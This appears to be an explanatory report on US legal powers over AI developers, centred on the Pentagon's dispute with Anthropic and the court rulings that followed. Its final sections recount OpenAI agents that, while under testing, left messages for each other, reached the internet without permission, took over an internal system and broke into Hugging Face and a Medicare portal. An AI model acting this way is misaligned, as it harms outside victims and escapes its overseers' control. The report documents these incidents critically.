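Anthropic could also rely on the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. On this argument, a developer chooses a model's values much as an editor chooses what to print, so an order to retrain Claude would force the company to express values it rejects.

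The Supreme Court has accepted part of this reasoning for other technology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognised that a website can be expressing itself when it decides which posts to show or remove, even if it uses an algorithm. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites whose message she opposed. Claude's published constitution gives Anthropic better evidence than most software companies have that its training is meant to express something.

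The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money. The universities objected to the military's exclusion of gay people, but the court decided that the law regulated what they did rather than what they said, and that they remained free to criticise the policy. Government lawyers could similarly argue that requiring Anthropic to supply a tool that works in autonomous weapons would leave it free to say whatever it likes about them. Few people would think that a model's output on a classified network expressed Anthropic's opinions.

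Several justices in *Moody* were also unsure how far its reasoning extends to automated decisions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that using AI to judge content might weaken the connection between the result and any person's protected choice. This problem is harder with a language model, because its developer cannot predict much of what it will write.

Whether an order compels expression may depend on which behaviour the government wants to change. If Claude refused to sort radar signals into missiles and aircraft, an order to remove that refusal would be hard to call compelled expression, because the output is a measurement used to do a job. An order to make Claude argue that mass surveillance is good for the country would be much closer to compelled expression. The Pentagon's demand lies between these cases, and no court has ruled on it.

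### The time each order would take

The regulation gives a company 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order, and 10 for one with the highest rating. For emergency preparedness orders, an agency may require an answer within 12 hours if it is preparing for an imminent hazard, or within six hours if the hazard has already occurred. Even six hours is much longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile, which takes about 30 minutes, or the 90 seconds in Emil Michael's example.

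That deadline applies only to the reply. A rated order must name a delivery date, and "immediately" does not count as one under the regulation. The Commerce Department can issue a directive, which takes precedence over rated orders and might be quicker, but an official would still have to draft it, send it and find somebody at the company to act on it.

None of the three orders would therefore help during an attack that lasts minutes. Even the simplest, an order to serve the Pentagon first, would make no difference if the model were already running on computers reserved for the Pentagon.

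A lawsuit could add delay. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do this within days. If the judge agreed, the Pentagon would have to wait for a ruling or an appeal.

These orders make more sense as preparation. The Pentagon could place a rated order in peacetime for extra computing capacity, a backup model or engineers on call, with delivery dates months ahead. H.R. 7688 could make this harder by limiting Title I to declared emergencies, because preparation for a missile attack is most useful before the attack, when no emergency may have been declared.

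The government may also benefit from the Act without using it. Baker has written that just having a power available can give officials "sufficient leverage" to get what they want through talks. Hegseth's threat did not work on Anthropic, but a similar threat might work on a company with less money or fewer other customers.

### The steel seizure case

If the Defense Production Act does not authorise an order, the president could claim constitutional authority as commander in chief. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that weapons production would continue.

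The Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, within eight weeks of his seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes when it revised labour law in 1947.

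The Defense Production Act was already in force at the time and included a procedure for taking property, but Truman had not used it. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. A future administration might say the same about rated orders during a missile attack, and it would have a far stronger case because Truman had weeks of warning.

Courts now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory, but he voted against Truman. He described three situations:

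- The president acts with Congress's express or implied permission. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can give him.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

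Jackson put Truman's seizure in the category of action against Congress's will. Orders to an AI developer would fall into different categories:

| Order | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon first | With permission | The Act expressly allows priority orders |
| Supply the model without restrictions | With permission, if allocation covers contract terms | Otherwise a court would have to decide whether Congress was silent or had refused |
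| Retrain the model | Disputed | It depends on a broad reading of "services" |
| Any of these after the Act expires | Silence or refusal | Congress would have let the power end |
| Lift a filter while missiles are in the air | Silence, but with a strong claim to act | The president has long had authority to repel a sudden attack |

A case about a retraining order could depend on whether Congress refused the president the power to issue it or was merely silent. Congress has never voted on whether the president may order a company to retrain a model, so the government could claim that Congress was silent. Anthropic could reply that Congress wrote a detailed statute about commanding industry, with limits and expiry dates, and that a president who goes beyond it is evading those limits, as Truman did.

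The last row in the table is closest to Michael's missile question. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court accepted that a president facing an invasion or rebellion must resist it without waiting for Congress. An order to lift the filter on a developer-hosted model during an attack would rest on that authority. A judge would probably treat the order leniently afterwards, and the company would probably obey without asking which statute it came under. But the argument depends on the attack being under way, so the president could not use it to keep the filter off once the danger had passed.

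*Youngstown* also concerned the seizure of whole businesses, while Anthropic's owners would keep control of their company under any of the three orders. The government could argue that telling a supplier how to perform a contract is less intrusive than a seizure. That argument might make a court more willing to read the statute broadly, but the government would still need a statute or a constitutional power.

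### The FBI and Apple

The closest precedent for ordering a company to change its software is a case that ended without a ruling. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed growing delays between guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past an iPhone's passcode. To comply, Apple would have had to write a special version of its operating system that removed the delays between passcode attempts and the risk of erasing the phone's data, and that let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

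Apple refused and asked her to withdraw the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It said the government was asking for a power Congress had never granted, that the software would endanger other customers if it leaked, and that forcing Apple to write code was compelled speech. The government answered that the order covered one phone and that Apple could keep the software under its control.

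The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because somebody outside the FBI had offered another way to get into the phone. A week later, the government reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that poor coordination within the FBI had delayed its search for outside help.

In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request in February 2016. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Investigators later obtained the passcode for that phone as well and dropped their appeal.

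As a result, no appeals court decided whether the government can make a company write software that weakens its own product, or whether forcing it to write code violates the First Amendment. The New York decision shows how one judge approached the problem but does not bind other courts.

Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel production, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in the courts' powers. But retraining a model could be a larger demand than changing a phone's software. Apple knew which software functions to change and could check that the phone accepted passcodes more quickly, while Anthropic would have no such simple way to check a retrained model.

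Both disputes also involved a claim that only one company could help. The FBI found another way to unlock the phone within weeks of saying it needed Apple, and the Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI. A judge asked to force a company to build something would want to know how hard the government had looked for an alternative.

### Wartime power over communications

Section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, part of a 1934 statute, gives the president separate powers over communications. During a war, he can give essential defence messages priority on communications carriers. If he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can also close wire communication facilities or let the government use and control them, with compensation for the owners. The closure or government control can last until six months after the war or threat ends. He can also take these steps with radio stations if he proclaims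 another kind of national emergency.

Congress extended the power of closure and control to wire communication facilities in January 1942, soon after Pearl Harbor. The law defines wire communication broadly to include sending writing and signals of all kinds by cable, along with the equipment and services incidental to sending them. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre answering requests over a cable is part of such a facility.

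The narrower reading is probably better. A cable company carries a customer's message, while an AI service receives the message and writes a new one in reply, so the model is more like a person at the end of a telephone line than the line itself. No president has used section 606 to take over an internet service, so courts have not decided how far it reaches.

On a broad reading, the president could try to use the power to cut a dangerous AI service off from the network, or to give military traffic priority on a cable to a cloud-hosted model. Even then, the power contains nothing about retraining a model or rewriting a contract, and it would have added very little to the Pentagon's control of Claude Gov.

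### Chinese law on supporting the state

China's statutes put more general duties on companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015 also requires them to give security and military bodies necessary support and assistance. Both duties apply without a contract or a declared emergency, and whether or not the company already sells the product concerned.

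China's 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law covers larger threats, namely those to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. In response to such a threat, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, can decide on full or partial mobilisation. The authorities may then impose special controls on information networks and requisition equipment and facilities from companies, which must hand them over and have a right to compensation. On paper, the law is harder to invoke than Title I of the Defense Production Act, because the American president can issue a priority order without any threat of war or a decision by the legislature.

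Lawyers disagree about how much China's intelligence law adds to older duties, since its wording is vague and refers back to other laws. The two countries differ more in what a company can do after receiving an order. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and a developer there would be unlikely to persuade one to block a demand from the security services. In the US, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued the government and won most of its claims in the first court to decide them.

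## Can the government exclude a developer that keeps its limits?

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Instead, he chose to exclude the company under two statutes that let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its systems. By late November 2026, a court in California had struck down his use of one statute, and an appeals court in Washington had upheld his use of the other.

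### Declining to buy and barring a company

Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, so neither court had to decide that question. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A writer at Lawfare likewise noted that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

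When the government declines to buy from a developer, the developer loses one customer, but when the government bars it, other customers have to leave too. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces Lin's first ruling, in which she gave two examples. President Trump's order prevented the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's prevented a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot from being a defence contractor.

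Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence.

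| Measure | Who had to stop using Claude | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and granted an injunction |
| Hegseth's post of the same day | Any company that did business with the military, even in its other work | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
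| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | The appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon had a reason to want more than the right to stop buying from Anthropic. It often received Claude inside other companies' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model. Government lawyers made this argument in California. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already appeared to cover risky subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for it, without restricting their work for others.

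### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. It passed the newer one, section 4713, as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, shortly after the government ordered its agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. The table draws on the US District Court for the Northern District of California for section 3252, and on the statute's text and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* for section 4713.

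| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretary of defense and the secretaries of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
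| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, after senior officials have found a significant risk |
| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Notice, then 30 days to respond before the decision |
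| Exception for urgency | None | The agency may act first and give notice as soon as practicable |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, but the agency may delay it in urgent cases |

Section 3252 gives the company no hearing, so it has no exception for urgent cases. Lin thought Congress had left out a hearing because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries, who generally have no right to one under the US Constitution. An American company does have that right, so Lin had to decide whether the Constitution required a warning even though the statute did not.

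Hegseth used both statutes on 3 March. Under section 4713, he declared that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, which allowed him to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. Anthropic told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The Pentagon's claim of urgency is hard to accept given its own timetable. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic's 30 days to respond would have taken up a sixth of that period. In that time the Pentagon could have tested replacements and put off new purchases without a designation. It could reply that a slow removal still has to start promptly, especially in the first week of a war with Iran. But it would still have to explain what harm Anthropic could have done in those 30 days that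 it could not do during the six months Hegseth wanted the company to keep supplying Claude.

### Michael's case against Anthropic

The designation under section 3252 depended on Michael's memorandum of 2 March. He completed it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the decision the next day.

Michael described a risk that grew during the contract talks, first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and again when it demanded an approval role in operations. He wrote that the risk grew further because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned Claude's use during active military operations.

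The claim about an approval role seems to have come from the missile question, since Michael later based it on the disputed meeting of 4 December in his declaration. He was treating the company's supposed answer about a future emergency as evidence that the company was already a danger.

Lin found almost nothing in the Pentagon's records to support the memorandum. They contained no mention of a possible supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, except in a contractor's report of 26 February, which offered no evidence of the alleged dangers. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

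A possible innocent explanation for that email is that Michael believed a signed contract would remove the danger. But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, the contract Michael was close to signing would not have made the Pentagon safe.

The Pentagon also missed several required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. He said a 2025 reorganisation had given his office this job for AI, though nobody had amended the regulation. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the records did not show that anyone had considered one. He also sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation of alternatives that the statute requires.

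In practice, these steps might have led an intelligence official who wasn't involved in the contract talks to ask how Anthropic could access a model on the Pentagon's systems, and to learn that it couldn't.

### The first rulings, in March and April

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. It restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* quotes her describing Trump's order as "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process". Debarment formally bans a company from receiving government contracts, and officials normally have to give the company notice and a chance to respond.

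The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask the higher court for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the injunction during the appeal. That was odd if the government believed Anthropic might sabotage military systems, though it may have been less worried because the section 4713 designation was still in force.

Anthropic had asked the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to suspend that designation. Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to this court. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order.

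A court considering such a request weighs the harm to each side while the case continues. The judges accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by WFMD. They weighed it against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". They agreed to hear the case quickly.

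The judges gave the war heavy weight in this order because they were reluctant to supervise military purchasing in wartime before hearing full arguments. They did not find that Claude endangered anyone in the war. Their caution is understandable, but the war also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep Claude. Anthropic pointed out in its request that Hegseth wanted the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months while he stopped contractors from using it. Suspending the designation would have interfered little with the war, because the Pentagon could still have chosen other models.

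### No urgency that excused the lack of warning

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and addressed urgency directly. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to warn a company and hear its answer before taking away something important, such as its right to compete for government contracts. Officials can act first if a warning would defeat the purpose. For example, warning a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank account would give the group time to move the money.

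Lin found no comparable danger in warning Anthropic. The company could not reach the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was already using, so government lawyers argued that a future model might contain hidden changes. But the Pentagon decided when to install new models, and it could have waited to install the next version until Anthropic had responded. Secrecy did not justify withholding a warning either, since the government had put its entire record on the court's public docket.

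Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that a designation would follow if Anthropic did not give way, so the company had three days' warning of the penalty. But it did not learn the factual case against it until it sued. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, a mistake the company could have corrected with a short technical explanation.

The government's later conduct also counted against its claim. Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos in April, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin saw no explanation for this if officials believed the company might poison its software. She also refused to delay her permanent injunction for a week, as the government had requested, because the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months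 without showing any harm.

Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Insisting on its terms for supplying a product did not make the company an adversary. Otherwise, she wrote, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust, and the limits Congress had set would mean nothing.

Thayer, whose think tank supported the Pentagon, agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable objection to depending on Anthropic, but it does little to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The Pentagon could have acted on the objection by choosing another supplier.

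### What "manipulate" means

The appeals court upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

The majority began with how Anthropic trains Claude. A developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks is deliberately changing how the model works. In the majority's view, this manipulates the model's design and operation, even if the developer does it openly and for good reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". He thought such manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk.

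Anthropic argued that the surrounding words limit the meaning of "manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the other items. Since the list includes sabotage and malicious functions, "otherwise manipulate" would mean other hostile acts. The majority disagreed because people can manipulate something without bad intent, and the statute uses the word twice, once for what someone does to a product and once for the effect on how it works.

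The differences between the two statutes help the majority. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and replaced "subvert" with "manipulate". It also added data extraction, which a company can do for ordinary commercial reasons. Judges usually assume that changes in wording are deliberate. The majority could therefore accept that Lin might be right about section 3252 and still rule for the Pentagon.

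There is also a practical argument for ignoring motive. If Claude refused to help an officer during an attack, it would make no difference to him whether Anthropic had trained the refusal out of malice or concern for safety. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority concluded the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract.

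But the two restrictions that caused the dispute were only contract terms and did not depend on trained refusals. The majority's reasoning is therefore strongest when read as a prediction that Anthropic might build its contractual limits into a later model.

Katsas had raised that possibility at the hearing in May. Axios quoted him as saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", so it hardly mattered whether the current model or the next one was dangerous. He had a point about the definition of a risk, because a statute about risk has to cover future dangers. But a danger three months away is a poor reason to skip a 30-day notice, since there would be time to give it.

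The ruling also covers much more than Anthropic's two restrictions. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon lets it run its own safety filters. On the majority's reading, all of these companies manipulate their products. The Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant, that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the court gave Hegseth wide discretion on these judgements. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to both the wider reading and the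 uncertainty it creates for contractors.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had joined the April order but disagreed with the final ruling. She wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of supply chain risk that lets the government blacklist a company, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

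She had already said at the hearing that she could find no evidence of malice "despite the best efforts" of Michael, who had accused the company of bad motives in his memorandum. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she also saw no support for the Pentagon's finding of a supply chain risk, "much less a significant" one. If she was right about the evidence, the designation would fail even if "manipulate" could sometimes cover conduct without a bad motive.

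Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar argument in reply. He accepted that the statute could be read more broadly or more narrowly. But he said that even if it covered a company whose carelessness left its product open to sabotage, Hegseth had not accused Anthropic of that.

Openness also matters for a practical reason: a buyer that knows about a restriction can prepare for it by negotiating, testing the product or buying another one. If a lorry has a published top speed, the army can decide whether it is fast enough. The army cannot prepare for a hidden device that stops the engine in battle, so a government needs special powers to deal with a supplier who secretly fits one.

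The majority could answer that Anthropic's openness about its contract did not make Claude predictable, because the Pentagon had no complete list of what the model would refuse. That is true, but no developer can provide such a list, so this is a reason to test every developer's models thoroughly.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) supports the narrower reading on historical grounds. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. Henderson's reading seems better. The majority explains "any person" well, but its definition of "manipulate" extends a power against dangerous suppliers to any supplier whose product has limits the Pentagon dislikes.

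### Where the courts disagreed about the Constitution

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the difference between the rulings. Anthropic also made constitutional claims in both courts. It won on free speech and due process in California but lost on both in Washington.

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the limits of military AI. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its statements to the press among his reasons for calling it a risk. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms privately. Lin did not believe this, because the company had kept its restrictions for about two years without losing the Pentagon's trust, and officials first raised the idea of designating it a risk after the dispute became public.

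The government normally has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to an ordinary citizen's. A court may have to weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's need to run its operations. Lin was judging Trump's order and Hegseth's post along with the section 3252 designation. She thought this test did not apply to measures as broad as a government-wide ban and a boycott, but that Anthropic would win under it anyway.

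The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. This gave the Pentagon a reason for the exclusion that did not depend on Anthropic's public statements. Hegseth's lawyers had also urged the judges to respect his "considered national-security judgment", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. Anthropic replied that he had abandoned his original claim about an "operational veto" and was now using a new claim to defend the designation.

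Courts have good reason to respect a military judgement about whether a product works. Just Security argues that courts should defer if the Pentagon decides Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military settings, but not if it uses a security label to punish a company for its public advocacy. This case is difficult because both motives may have been present. A judge who looks mainly at whether the official reason is plausible will tend to side with the Pentagon, while one who also examines the timing and the angry posts will tend to side with Anthropic.

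The disagreement about notice is harder to explain. On 18 August the same appeals court had decided a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin described the ruling as requiring the government to warn a company and let it respond before labelling it a security risk, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that Anthropic sent the judges a new decision on 19 August, almost certainly this one. Five weeks later the majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim.

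One possible distinction is that Hegseth had formally declared an urgent interest under a statute that allowed him to postpone notice, but his declaration is not evidence that the need was urgent. If a court accepts it without asking what would have gone wrong during the 30 days, officials can skip the hearing whenever they choose, even when no attack or other emergency is near.

Letting the company respond after it is excluded can repair some of this damage. The Pentagon allowed Anthropic to request reconsideration, and Anthropic received the decision in early June, three months after the exclusion took effect. By then, contractors had already started looking for alternatives to Claude.

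### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. The court will rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges agree. If they do, the court will normally set aside the September judgment and consider the case afresh.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted that it would succeed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split with Lin and the breadth of the majority's definition also give the judges reasons to reconsider the case.

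In the California case, the appeals court had granted both sides' request to pause the government's challenge to the March injunction until the Washington court ruled. After the September decision, the National Law Review reported no further action in California beyond Lin's permanent injunction.

For now, a defence contractor can use Claude to answer its customers' questions but cannot use it in its work for the Pentagon. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, contractors could use Claude in Pentagon work again wherever their contracts allow it, though the Pentagon would still not have to buy it.

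## Emergencies caused by AI systems themselves

In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon wanted an AI system to keep working and feared that its developer would interfere. If an AI system causes the emergency, the government may instead want it stopped, and often only the developer can stop it. The developer may also be the only one who knows about the emergency.

This was the situation in two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In both, the company was running agents internally with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the agents got into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

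### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that stores and shares AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. Most of the dates in this table come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Who knew or decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
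| Late May | An OpenAI team | Saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed the hacking tests |
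| 11–13 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the attack, which it had reported to the police without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Followed up a new alert, found the connection, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests |
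| 21 July | The public | Learned from OpenAI that its agents were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself. It could tell that the attacker was "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI had records that would have shown this but did not know to check them. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face recognised some of them.

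The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but stopping that test might not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from later tests. The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered more. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents controlled an internal system. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although one of its teams had noticed some of this communication in May.

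Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore did not assess the decision of 27 June, which the public knows about from OpenAI's own account. That account was candid enough for Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) to conclude that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

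### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 California time, early on 19 June in Australia, an agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent read files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

The Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what they contain, and its dates make it possible to separate the delays:

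| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia once its staff read their email |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a report to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, they began checking whether the weakness was real, and they took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

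Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had stayed silent because it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Checking the facts first is reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the time of the more than 100 organisations OpenAI has now notified. But a short warning in August, without a full investigation, would have been enough for Services Australia to take a statistics website offline.

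ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable. His government also had some interest in delay. On 18 September the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would try to stop OpenAI from publishing anything about the breach "without mutual agreement".

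Developers other than OpenAI have also been slow. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July went unnoticed for 72 days.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

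The US government acted much faster in June against a model that had not caused any known disaster. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an export control directive to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

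*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had examined a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the concern. It wrote that the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge who was right.

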